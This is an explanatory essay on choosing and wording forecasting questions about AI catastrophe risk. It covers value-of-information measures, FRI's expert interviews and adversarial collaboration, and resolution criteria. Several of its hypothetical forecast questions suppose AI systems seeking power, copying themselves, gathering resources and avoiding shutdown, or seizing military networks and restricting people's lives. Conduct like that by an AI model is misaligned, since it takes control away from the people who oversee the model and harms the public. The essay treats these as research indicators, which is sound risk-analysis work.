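Psychologists and statisticians have proposed other ways to measure how useful a question is. One family uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a yes is in futures where U happens than in futures where it doesn't. Dafoe's standard for an accurate indicator comes close to asking for a high likelihood ratio. Another measure is the expected absolute change in belief, which some researchers call impact:

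impact = q|p₁ − p| + (1 − q)|p₀ − p|

Dai and colleagues note that these measures can rank the same questions differently from VOI, citing a survey by Jonathan Nelson (2005) and a paper by Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica (2019). An invented example shows how much the rankings can differ. The forecaster who gives an AI disaster a 5 percent chance compares the grid attack with two more cruxes. The first is whether an AI system will take control of a military network by 2030, and the second is whether an AI system acting on its own will gain control of a nuclear weapon by then.

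| | Grid attack | Military network | Nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 20% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Disaster risk after a yes | 15% | 60% | 80% |
| Disaster risk after a no | 2.5% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| Relative risk | 3 | 12 | 16 |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 3.4 | 28.5 | 76 |
| Expected absolute change | 4.0 points | 3.3 points | 0.15 points |
| VOI | 0.030 bits | 0.054 bits | 0.003 bits |
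| Share of maximum VOI | 10% | 19% | 1% |

The nuclear weapon has the highest likelihood ratio, the grid attack has the highest expected absolute change, and the military network has the highest VOI. The grid attack has a higher VOI than the nuclear weapon despite its lower likelihood ratio, and a lower VOI than the military network despite its higher expected absolute change.

The likelihood ratio is the right measure for an answer that is already known. Multiplying the forecaster's odds by the ratio gives her new odds. For example, odds of 1 to 19 multiplied by 76 become 4 to 1, or 80 percent. But the ratio leaves out how likely the answer is, and she will almost certainly never see a yes on the nuclear weapon question. Relative risk has the same defect. Dai and colleagues attribute this objection to earlier work by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at FRI, who adopted VOI because it accounts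 for both the size of an update and its probability.

Choosing between absolute change and VOI is harder. Expected absolute change gives a move from 50 to 51 percent the same weight as a move from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, while VOI measured in KL divergence gives the second move about 80 times as much. That seems right for someone trying to understand a rare risk, since the second move multiplies the risk by eleven. It is less obviously right for someone calculating expected loss, because each percentage point adds the same amount wherever it falls. A funder comparing several cruxes should use both measures.

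### One extreme answer

The respondent who reached 25 percent also shows how much one person can change an average. Eight superforecasters answered that question, and their mean score was 3.55 percent, the highest for any question that resolved by 2030. The mean for the other seven was about 0.5 percent. Those seven thought the crux far more likely than this respondent did, at 18 percent on average, but three of them wouldn't have changed their estimate of extinction if the question had resolved yes, and one would have lowered it.

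McCaslin and colleagues kept the mean as their main result, arguing that an apparent outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population. This is a fair argument against the obvious alternative, the median, which they used to rank the superforecasters' answers in an earlier screening round. If three of the eight people had good reason to find a question important, the median would give their answers almost no weight. But with only eight people, the mean can't show whether an outlier represents a faction or is just one person's uncharacteristic answer.

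They also converted each person's scores to z-scores, which count how many standard deviations a score lies above or below that person's own average. This limits the influence of any one answer, because if someone rates 13 questions, no single rating can be more than about 3.5 standard deviations above their average. On this measure, a different question ranked first for 2030, on whether experts would judge extinction-level pathogens to be possible and soon practical to make. But z-scores don't show how much anyone expects to learn. The question with the superforecasters' highest average z-score, which combined high investment in AI with poor progress on safety, removed only 0.54 percent of their uncertainty.

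As a third check, McCaslin and colleagues simulated other groups by resampling the respondents and counted how often each question beat the others. The question about AI restricting people's lives won 83 percent of these comparisons and the pathogens question won 75 percent, so the first question's result is less likely to be due to chance than its mean alone suggests. Still, resampling only reuses the opinions of the eight respondents. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference between the average scores of any two questions.

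### Small errors in tiny probabilities

A small error in one answer could have greatly changed the score of the respondent who got 25 percent. If this person had put extinction at 0.05 percent instead of 0.1, with the other two answers unchanged, the score would have been 62 percent of the maximum. At 0.4 percent, it would have been 4.5 percent. One superforecaster did revise an extinction estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 percent between the main survey in 2023 and a later one in 2024. The score is just as sensitive to the other inputs. If the respondent had put the crux at 0.05 percent, a slip of one decimal place, the score would have fallen from 25 to 2.3 percent.

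Dividing by the maximum doesn't help, since the maximum depends on the same tiny probability. The simplest check is to repeat the calculation with each input halved and doubled, and see whether the ranking changes. A better check is to ask the same people again. McCaslin and colleagues could do this because their superforecasters had already answered most of the questions in the screening round, spending about a minute on each. In that round, the 25 percent respondent's answers gave the same question, with the same wording, a score of 1.8 percent.

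This person was not unusual. Across the questions for 2030, the correlation between people's quick and considered scores was practically zero (0.03). A question on revenue from deep learning (the technique behind most current AI) scored zero in every respondent's quick answers, then came second in the main survey. People may have thought harder the second time, but if so, one-minute answers are a poor way to decide which questions deserve more thought.

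For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the correlation between scores in the two rounds was 0.99, but much of that probably comes from one question that scored high because of a single respondent in both rounds. Among the questions below the top two, correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4. An extreme answer can dominate a correlation just as it can a mean, so a retest should also compare the rankings.

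### Averaging before or after

A group's score also depends on whether the analyst calculates VOI for each person and averages the results, or averages everyone's probabilities first and calculates a single VOI. Suppose two forecasters both put U at 10 percent and a crux at 50 percent. One would move U to 15 percent after a yes and 5 percent after a no, and the other would do the reverse. Each expects the answer to remove 4.5 percent of her uncertainty. But if the analyst averages their probabilities first, the group's probability of U stays at 10 percent after either answer, so the crux's VOI is zero.

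Another crux, also 50 percent likely, would move both forecasters to 12 percent after a yes and 8 percent after a no. It is worth 0.7 percent of the maximum by either method, so it ranks below the divisive crux if the analyst averages last and above it if she averages first. She should average first if she adopts the group's average forecast as her own, and last if she is looking for events that would change individual minds. In the latter case, she should also note that the divisive crux has a negative VOD, because the two forecasters agree now and won't afterward.

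FRI calculates a score for each person and then averages the scores. Readers who try to reproduce its results from the published average answers will therefore get different numbers, and sometimes impossible ones. For the question about AI restricting people's lives, the superforecasters' average probability was 16 percent and their average relative risk was 13.4. The product of these averages is 2.1, but the coherence rule allows at most 1. This happened even though the software had checked each person's answers separately. The 39 percent and 1.9 in the invented crux above are the same group's averages for the pathogens question. Combined with the group's average estimate of extinction, they give a score of 3.6 percent, but the average of the individual scores was 1.4 percent. A study should publish the individual answers, or at least the median and range, so that readers can try both methods.

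### When the answer arrives

None of these formulas contains a date, so two cruxes with the same probabilities have the same VOI even if one resolves in 2030 and the other in 2070. This favors late questions, because more of the relevant events have happened by the time they resolve. As an extreme case, suppose the forecaster who puts a disaster before 2050 at 5 percent thinks that nine-tenths of the risk falls before 2045. The question "Has the disaster happened by 2045?" would then remove 84 percent of her uncertainty, but a yes would come too late to prevent anything. *The promise of conditional forecasting* recommends banning cruxes whose criteria overlap with those of the ultimate question, which would exclude this question but not one about a separate event in 2045 that nearly always comes just before the disaster.

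McCaslin and colleagues rank questions that resolve by 2030 separately from those that resolve later. The AI experts they surveyed expected the later questions to remove 5.9 percent of their uncertainty on average, against 0.63 percent for those resolving by 2030, so a single list would have put mostly distant questions at the top. Separate lists still don't show how much information is worth giving up for an answer twenty years sooner, which is a matter of decision value rather than VOI.

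## Finding candidate questions with experts and with opponents

VOI can rank only questions that someone has already thought of. FRI has tried two ways to find good candidates. Its researchers interviewed specialists one at a time about events that would change their minds. They also brought together people who disagree about AI risk and had them look for events that would bring their views closer. All eight superforecasters who rated questions for the first project took part in the second, as did many of the experts, so the two sets of results aren't independent.

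### An hour with each expert

McCaslin and colleagues ran the interviews as part of a project that lasted from May 2022 to October 2023. Each one-on-one interview took about 60 minutes. In the first ten minutes or less, the interviewer explained what a conditional tree is and offered $1,000 if a question from the interview proved to be among the most valuable in the project. The interviewee then gave a starting forecast of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Many interviewees hesitated over the figure, and one would say only that it was between 0.1 and 50 percent.

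The interviewer and interviewee spent most of the hour building a path toward extinction. The interviewee took a date, such as 2030, and thought of events that might happen by then and would change her forecast. She chose one that she considered at least 10 percent likely and described it in detail. She then gave a new probability of extinction, assuming the event had happened. Next, she moved to a later date, looked for a stronger sign of danger, and updated her forecast again. Most paths were meant to have three dates. The researchers began with 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these dates worked poorly for people who expected rapid AI progress, so they let interviewees choose their own. If someone already thought extinction very likely, the interviewer might ask for signs of safety instead.

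The 10 percent rule excludes events that would be alarming but will almost certainly never happen. However, the rule could apply to each step on a path, given the steps before it. If three events in a row each have a 10 percent chance given the previous ones, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. The last event on a path can therefore be a strong sign of danger and still make a poor question today, though it may become a good one if the earlier events happen.

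A team of eight, including the three interviewers, wrote the resolvable questions afterward from notes, so interviewees didn't have to. For each idea, the team drafted several versions and considered how each might resolve yes or no for the wrong reasons. They also adjusted thresholds that would have made the answer nearly certain. One interviewee had described a "warning shot" in which AI systems lock many people out of some important part of administrative life, perhaps by blacklisting them, and the response is inadequate. The finished question resolves yes if any one of several events happens by 2030, including AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's people for a year or more, or stopping at least 5 percent of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

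These thresholds make the question much easier to resolve, but the writers dropped the interviewee's condition that the response be inadequate, which may have changed what a yes would mean. The experts who later rated this question thought a yes would nearly double the risk of extinction. Will Aldred, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, found this surprising because such an event might also reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that these experts might not expect this kind of event to provoke a useful response. It added that the worried group in the project with opponents said a different series of warning shots, which killed many people or did great damage, would lower their estimates. A question that specifies whether the response failed would separate the two effects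 Aldred described.

### Whose warning signs

The 24 interviewees were 21 experts and three superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues wanted people who expected advanced AI soon and people who expected it late, with high and low estimates of the risk in each group. They found the experts through their own funders and contacts, and then through those people's recommendations. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10 percent and only one put it below 1 percent, whereas the median expert in the XPT had said 3 percent. McCaslin and colleagues included the three superforecasters, who all gave figures below 10 percent, partly to correct this imbalance.

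The questions are therefore mostly warning signs chosen by people who are worried about AI. Fifteen of the 21 experts named signs related to alignment, and ten named concrete harms. Skeptical superforecasters, whose ratings are described below, found several of the questions more informative than popular ones. This partly answers the objection that questions from such a sample matter only to people who already share its views.

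The interviews produced some ideas that forecasting platforms lacked. One member of the team compared 31 ideas about alignment with the platforms' existing questions. Those questions fully or mostly covered only two of the ideas and partly covered 12, leaving 17 mostly or wholly uncovered. Platforms had particularly few questions on whether AI systems would seek power and on what developers think of alignment work. This is one person's judgment, but it fits with many interviewees' comments that the exercise made them think in new ways.

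### Cutting 75 questions to 13

The interviews yielded 75 questions. Rating them all at 20 minutes each would have taken every respondent 25 hours, so McCaslin and colleagues screened them first. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. Five colleagues and collaborators who knew the experts' views well stood in for the experts, ranking the questions and making quick forecasts on their favorites.

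The researchers then chose 13 questions for the full survey. Most had scored well with the superforecasters or the stand-ins, or looked likely to change the disagreement between them. To check the screening, the researchers also included two questions picked at random from those both groups had ranked in the bottom half. The last two were the most upvoted AI questions on Metaculus, one for around 2030 and one for later.

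The eight superforecasters answered all 13 questions, spending about 20 minutes on each. The 11 experts had less time, so each answered three or six questions chosen at random. A later survey of the superforecasters covered eight more platform questions and two interview questions that the screening had eliminated.

One of those two eliminated questions later got the highest score of any question the superforecasters rated. It asks whether AI systems will unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and a panel of experts will then find that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. The experts also gave their second-highest score for 2030 to one of the questions picked at random from the bottom half, which asks whether AI systems will be spending more than $1 million a year on purchases they make on their own.

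The stand-ins did especially badly on questions that resolve by 2030. Their ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own, meaning they tended to rate highly the questions that the experts rated low. On later questions they did moderately well, with a positive correlation of about 0.4. Each correlation is based on only six or seven questions, so neither is reliable. But the stand-ins, who were colleagues who had talked at length with the experts, still couldn't tell which near-term events the experts would find informative. Anyone who plans to save money by simulating experts' answers, with people or software, should first check the simulation against some real answers.

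### The questions each group valued

The table shows the questions that scored highest in one group or the other. Each score is the average share of a respondent's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove.

| Question | Resolves by | Skeptical superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
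| AI systems restrict many people's money, votes or movement | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that was seeking power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and soon practical | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high, and progress on safety is poor | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
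| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence (from Metaculus) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI spends over $1 million a year on its own purchases | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The superforecasters gave their highest scores mostly to questions about concrete harms, while the experts preferred questions about alignment and advanced capabilities. The groups agreed most on two questions. Both ranked the question about AI restricting people's lives first among those resolving by 2030, and both gave the question about power-seeking reasonably good scores. An organization that wants a short list of questions acceptable to both skeptics and worried people could start with these two.

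The question of whether the world will lack aligned advanced AI in 2070 divided the groups most. A yes would raise the experts' average estimate of extinction risk by half but lower the superforecasters' by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters thought a world without aligned advanced AI in 2070 would probably have no advanced AI. The experts may have been imagining a world full of powerful, misaligned systems. A yes is consistent with both worlds, so it could be good or bad news. Two separate questions, on whether advanced AI exists and whether it is aligned, would be easier to interpret.

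All these scores come from very few people. One respondent accounted for most of the 3.55 percent score, and a single strong opinion also raised the 6.34 percent score for the question about a million deaths. The experts' top question depends less on one person, and it did well when the researchers resampled the answers. But even the difference between its 14.71 percent score and the experts' lowest score for a later question, 0.25 percent, was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = .64). The table is therefore more useful for choosing questions to ask a larger group than for deciding which question is best.

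### Against the platforms' favorites

For the comparison with existing platforms, McCaslin and colleagues picked ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another large forecasting site, mainly by number of participants. They then compared the superforecasters' scores for these ten with the scores for 13 interview questions: 11 from the main survey and the two that the screening had eliminated.

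Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant (p = .10). A platform question about AI and movies scored 0.00 percent, although it had 1,023 traders, more than any other question the researchers considered on Manifold.

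The result for 2030 doesn't depend on the one extreme respondent. Without the question about AI restricting people's lives, the other six interview questions still average 0.83 percent, about seven times the platform questions' average. The result for later dates is more fragile, because removing the question about a million deaths reduces the advantage from elevenfold to less than fivefold.

The choice of judges is a more serious weakness. Only the skeptical superforecasters rated all ten platform questions. The experts rated two, and they ranked one of these, the Metaculus question on human-level AI, third among all 13 questions in the main survey. By their scores, the interview questions for later dates averaged only 1.4 times as informative as the Metaculus question. The interview questions for 2030 averaged nearly five times as informative as the experts' other platform question, about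 a long-standing bet on the Turing test. One platform question per period is too few to estimate an average, but the interview questions' ninefold advantage among skeptics may be much smaller among worried experts.

The comparison also tests several things at once. The interview questions came from experts who were trying to be informative and had a path structure to guide them. Writers adjusted the thresholds, and the same superforecasters took part in a screening round. The platform questions were selected only by popularity. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a deliberate search for informative questions should be expected to beat questions that nobody chose for that purpose. Their result is good evidence that popularity is a poor guide, but it doesn't show that conditional trees work better than asking the same experts to email their three best warning signs. A study that tried both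 would cost little more and be much more useful to anyone choosing a method.

It is also unclear how the other 62 interview questions would have scored. The two that the researchers picked at random from the bottom half scored 0.02 and 0.26 percent with the superforecasters, no better than the platform questions. The ninefold advantage is also small in absolute terms, since the average interview question for 2030 would remove only about 1.2 percent of a superforecaster's uncertainty.

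### Putting opponents together

An interview can show what would change one person's mind, but not whether the same event would change the mind of someone on the other side. An adversarial collaboration is designed to find this out. People who disagree work together, often with a neutral moderator, and each side has to describe the other's view fairly. They then try to agree in advance on what evidence would move each of them toward the other's position. The trial of near-term indicators that Karger described was an adversarial collaboration that FRI ran in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the method and results.

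The project had 22 participants, 11 skeptics and 11 people worried about AI risk. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the XPT. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. FRI selected both groups for their opposing views and their ability to discuss those views well, so the gap between the groups doesn't represent disagreement among experts in general.

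Their ultimate question, which was broader than the one in the interviews, was whether AI will cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This included extinction, but also a collapse that, for at least a million years, leaves fewer than 1 million people alive or the world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

The search for cruxes lasted eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. Both had to summarize the other's position and then suggest events, usually by 2030, that would change their estimates. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls and used a private forum to start discussions of topics that seemed promising, such as robotics and policy. The skeptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts.

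The participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas and also considered suggestions from the tree interviews. Every two weeks, the staff chose about 11 of the most promising and quickly turned them into forecasting questions. Participants spent around ten minutes on each, estimating how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI used these answers to calculate how likely a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen. Of the 33 questions that reached this stage, the staff rewrote four more carefully, and participants spent about an hour on each of those.

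### The strongest cruxes

The crux that would do most to reduce the disagreement was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organization that tests advanced AI systems would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues found that either answer would move one side toward the other. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments for AI risk, but they would become more worried if someone demonstrated these abilities. The worried group would become less worried if AI kept advancing for years and nobody found these abilities.

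To measure how much a question would reduce disagreement, FRI paired skeptics with worried participants and looked at the middle pair. Their estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, and they could expect the answer to narrow the gap to about 21.5 points, a reduction of just over 5 percent.

Even this figure depends on how participants read the question. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what it would mean for an AI system to avoid being shut down. It could mean keeping copies of itself running on several commercial cloud services, so that others could take over if one were deleted. Or it could mean breaking into secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought would be much harder. If the two camps had different meanings in mind, part of their apparent disagreement was about the wording.

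Individual participants could learn more than the pairs could. For at least half of each group, some question would remove at least 5 to 10 percent of their uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples, both using a question with a 20 percent chance of resolving yes. A worried person who starts at 25 percent would fall to 6.2 percent after a yes and rise to 29.7 percent after a no, which removes about 5 percent of her uncertainty. A skeptic who starts at 1 percent would rise to 3.37 percent after a yes and fall to 0.41 percent after a no, which removes about 9 percent.

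The worried group and the skeptics mostly valued different questions. The worried group's best cruxes were about alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The interviews had found a similar split, though some of the same people took part in both. One side can therefore learn a lot from an answer while the disagreement stays almost the same. A funder who wants to persuade skeptics should pay for realistic tests of dangerous behavior before more research on whether alignment is solvable, even if the worried group would learn more from that research.

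The question of whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk was also highly informative for both groups. This makes sense if people expect their peers to respond to good evidence, although Rosenberg and colleagues note that people may also simply conform. In either case, it is a poor indicator for an agency to monitor, because the evidence that changes experts' minds appears before their minds change. The agency would do better to watch for that evidence.

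Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes, although they are common topics in public debate. But two months after the collaboration ended, superforecasters from the skeptic group ranked the question about deep learning revenue second for 2030 in the tree survey, so the weak scores may be due to the exact wording of the questions or to unstable answers.

Readers can check the results using the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, which contains the analysis code and each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias. They can also recalculate the rankings with a different measure of disagreement.

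### Why neither side moved much

By the end of the project, the worried group's median had fallen from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of those six attributed the change to events outside the project. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4, and the public and policymakers were starting to take the risk more seriously. One participant's estimate fell from 60 to 30 percent, partly because a coordinated slowdown in AI research seemed more likely.

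This unplanned test of what changes worried people's minds suggests that they learn from near-term evidence about society's response. A question about whether major governments will adopt binding rules by a given date might therefore be a good candidate for them. But the test was small, and those three people could have been looking for a reason to update after weeks of discussion.

Some readers of the XPT results had suspected that participants disagreed because they hadn't understood each other or spent enough time on AI. The collaboration provides moderate evidence against this. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists largely matched the other side's own. Both sides knew, for example, that skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and that worried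 participants thought companies had strong incentives to be careless. A few participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and someone can repeat an argument accurately without grasping why others find it convincing. But more discussion of the same kind seems unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

Small changes in belief are also found outside debates about AI. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change in beliefs, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Some of those scholars had learned from joint studies the conditions under which each side's theory held. The participants in FRI's project could not run such a study because they disagreed about what would happen over the rest of the century.

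Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why questions resolving by 2030 explained so little. Most of the time until 2100 comes after 2030. The skeptics' estimates were also so low that, by the coherence rule, they couldn't expect a large increase. The participants might also have missed better questions, or a combination of answers, which FRI didn't ask about in this project, might move people more than any single one.

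Another possible reason is that the two camps pictured different events when they considered a yes answer. If the question is whether an AI system will resist being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that defies a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a minor software fault that technically meets the criteria. The skeptic would hardly change her estimate after such a fault, but she might if she pictured the same event as her opponent. If the camps did picture different events, the cruxes would look weaker than they are, and more specific questions might work better.

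The participants' longer-term forecasts suggest that they disagree about when AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Whether AI will eventually become highly capable is not a crux for them, because both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The median probability was 88 percent in the worried group and 90 percent among the skeptics.

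They also gave similar answers to a broader question about the next thousand years, which covered extinction from AI, the loss of half the human population through misaligned AI, and very low human well-being because of AI. The worried group put the chance of at least one of these at 40 percent, and the skeptics put it at 30 percent. This question had both a later deadline and a wider range of harms than the original, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the agreement. The groups still disagreed when the original question was made less extreme without extending the deadline. The worried group gave a 32 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the skeptics gave 1 percent. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about speed.

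Before spending months looking for cruxes, researchers should ask both camps about several versions of the ultimate question, with different deadlines and degrees of harm. If the camps agree on the version that matters for a decision, the search may be unnecessary. One skeptic in the project argued that a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity should lead to the same policy, because both are much too high. For someone with that view, even a crux that closed the whole gap between those forecasts would not change which policy to choose.

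The groups also reasoned differently. Besides citing the precedents that Lohn discusses, the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics distrusted as a basis for forecasts. No event by 2030 is likely to settle how much to trust such arguments, although a dramatic success or failure of one might have some effect.

A critical essay, *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, praises the collaboration for identifying cruxes and measuring how much disagreement they explain, but its author still couldn't use the cruxes to update his models of the world. This is a fair complaint about a ranking without explanations. An agency can use a score to choose which event to watch for, but if something similar happens that doesn't quite meet the criteria, the agency needs to know why the event mattered. The participants' explanations of the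 METR question give those reasons, and they may be more useful than the question's 5 percent score.

### When the labor is worth it

The interviews took less of participants' time than the collaboration did. Based on the times that McCaslin and colleagues give, the interviews, the superforecasters' screening and the surveys took participants a little over 100 hours in total. The collaboration took about 1,200 hours, if the median for each camp is typical. Neither estimate includes staff time, which may have exceeded participants' time for the interviews, since eight people worked on writing the questions.

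Interviews are worth this effort when a topic is important, the people who understand it best aren't writing public questions, and the researchers have time to rate the results properly. McCaslin and colleagues reserve the full process for high-value topics with large research budgets. A lab that must decide next month whether to release a model would do better to ask a few testers directly.

An adversarial collaboration makes sense when a disagreement is blocking a decision and someone needs to know whether waiting for evidence would resolve it. FRI's answer was disappointing but useful. If the best question for 2030 closes only 5 percent of the gap between the camps, a government that postpones action until they agree will probably still be waiting after 2030. It would do better to look for policies that both camps could accept at their current estimates. A smaller project could have produced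 the same result, though. Most of the 250 ideas never became questions, and a pilot with a few pairs might have shown early that near-term cruxes were weak.

McCaslin and colleagues propose several ways to make the interviews cheaper. Interviewers could ask for fewer indicators, and writers could turn only one or two from each interview into questions. With 24 interviews, this would produce 24 to 48 questions instead of 75. Interviewees could also choose their own most important indicators, so researchers would rely less on one-minute forecasts or stand-ins to screen them. This is probably the safest saving, because the screening was one of the weakest parts of the original study.

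They also suggest paying a wider public to propose or filter questions. This could provide many more candidates, but experts may not take part. They are busy, care little about a platform's points or small prizes, and need time to learn a new website. In FRI's study, experts were willing to be interviewed but much less interested in rating questions afterward. A project with a limited budget for experts should therefore reserve some of it for ratings from the start.

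Another proposal is to use language models to conduct interviews, combine the answers or filter the results. Researchers have since begun to test whether AI systems can write good cruxes themselves. More modestly, a model could draft several wordings of an expert's idea during the interview, so that she can reject any that lose her meaning. The interviewee who described the administrative warning shot could then have insisted on keeping the inadequate response in the wording.

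Forecasting platforms could also help by collecting conditional forecasts and letting users sort questions by VOI, or by rewarding people who write informative questions. FRI has posted several of its best questions on two platforms to see whether people will answer them. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that long, technical questions are less fun to forecast than popular ones. If so, platforms may have to pay forecasters to answer the long, technical ones.

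## Writing questions whose resolution can be trusted

Indicators that come from interviews and debates are usually loosely worded, such as "AI can do long research tasks unaided." Nobody can resolve that until a question writer specifies how long the tasks are, how much help people may give, and who judges the results. These choices can change the answer, and they affect how informative it is about the ultimate question.

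### Several versions of one idea

McCaslin and colleagues gave their question writers a template for comparing different versions of an expert's idea. It covered how each version might go wrong, how much of the idea it captured, how efficiently it did so, how practical it would be to resolve and how much effort it would require from forecasters. The writer and a reviewer then chose a version together.

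A question's resolution criteria can produce a false yes, where events meet the criteria but what the expert had in mind has not happened, or a false no, where it has happened but does not meet the criteria.

One candidate measure for long research tasks is the time horizon, which METR (2026) estimates for the AI models it tests. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The table compares this version with three others. McCaslin and colleagues used a form of the journal version in one of their questions.

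| Version | A false yes | A false no |
|---|---|---|
| A model's time horizon reaches one month | The model exploits flaws in the test | The test has no tasks that long |
| A developer says its AI finished a month-long project alone | Staff quietly fixed its mistakes | The developer keeps the result secret |
| Good journals publish three review articles written only by AI | The articles summarize research but contain none | Journals refuse articles written by AI |
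| AI completes half of the month-long projects in an independent trial | The answers were already online | The judges dislike an unfamiliar but correct method |

It is easy to overlook false noes, where a question resolves no even though AI has the capability the question was meant to measure. One expert described an AI that could go through college and then enter a profession. The question based on that description requires a system to score below 70 percent on every exam for an economics degree before it takes the courses, and at least 90 percent afterward. A system that already knew economics would fail the first condition, so a more capable AI could cause the question to resolve no.

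The independent trial captures the research idea best, but it is the only version that would need funding. Resolving the question from a developer's statement is free but lets the developer control the answer.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI disaster at 5 percent. She thinks this risk depends partly on the length of the longest project that AI systems will be able to complete unaided by the end of 2028. These invented figures show what she would learn from four possible thresholds.

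| Length of project, in human working time | Chance of a yes | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 97% | 5.1% | 1.0% | 0.001 bits |
| One month | 50% | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.015 bits |
| One year | 10% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 0.025 bits |
| Ten years | 1% | 32.0% | 4.7% | 0.005 bits |

She is almost certain that AI will pass the one-week threshold, so a yes would barely change her estimate. A yes at ten years would alarm her, but she will almost certainly never see one. The one-year threshold is the most informative, although she thinks a yes is only 10 percent likely.

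This goes against the common rule of setting a question's threshold where the outcome is most uncertain. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave this rule to the AI agents that wrote their questions, and said that the final forecast should ideally fall between 30 and 70 percent. The rule suits their purpose of telling good forecasters from bad ones. Someone who wants to learn about a rare disaster should instead collect conditional forecasts at several thresholds and compare the results.

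Moving a threshold can also change what the question means. One expert told McCaslin and colleagues that it would be worrying if the heads of safety at leading AI organizations put the chance that advanced AI built with existing techniques would cause extinction at 95 percent. The finished question resolves yes if their median answer is above 50 percent, which makes a yes more likely but less alarming.

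Summaries can hide such changes. McCaslin and colleagues summarize another question as AI systems spending over $1 million a year on their own purchases. That was the expert's figure, but the full criteria don't include it. They can be met, for example, if an executive of a large company states that AI does at least 40 percent of its purchasing unaided, or if products that make complex purchases on their own reach a million users. A forecaster who relied on the summary would be answering a different and much easier question.

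### Naming the source, the date and the resolver

A question's source has to exist when the question resolves. Bosse and colleagues told their agents not to rely on a one-off report that a consulting firm might never publish, but they allowed regular publications. They also asked for a start date, a deadline and a time zone. Figures for the last months before a deadline often appear after it, so a writer should set a deadline for the event and a later date for settling the answer.

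Backup sources can create problems too. McCaslin and colleagues' question about deep learning revenue accepts a figure from any of four market research firms. It can still be resolved if one firm closes, but the highest estimate decides the answer. Another of their questions depends on whether the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose definition of dangerous AI the expert had used, is at least 90 percent confident that such a system exists. If he is unavailable, a panel decides. This arrangement is better because the panel replaces him rather than giving the question a second chance to resolve yes.

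With these details settled, the loose sentence about research might become:

> Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2028 (UTC), will one AI system complete at least five of the ten research projects in a trial by the named institute? Each project must have taken a skilled researcher at least 160 working hours, and its results must be unpublished when the trial begins. The system receives the original researcher's brief and data, and no further human help. Three specialists with no ties to the developer judge each result, and at least two must accept it. If the institute has not announced a decision by March 31, 2029, the named resolver decides from the trial's records. If the trial did not take place, the resolver annuls the question.

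Annulling a question means withdrawing it without resolving it yes or no. The example uses the one-month threshold because unpublished projects that took a year are hard to find. By the forecaster's figures, the one-month threshold provides about 40 percent less information than the one-year threshold would.

### A question with many clauses

The question about AI restricting people's lives resolves yes if AI systems anywhere do enough of any one of five things: freeze people's assets, stop them from voting, limit their movement, cut their internet access, or keep them out of housing or jobs. The movement clause requires restrictions on more than 3 percent of a country's residents for at least three months. For comparison, the US No Fly List had 81,000 people on it in 2016, far less than 1 percent of the population.

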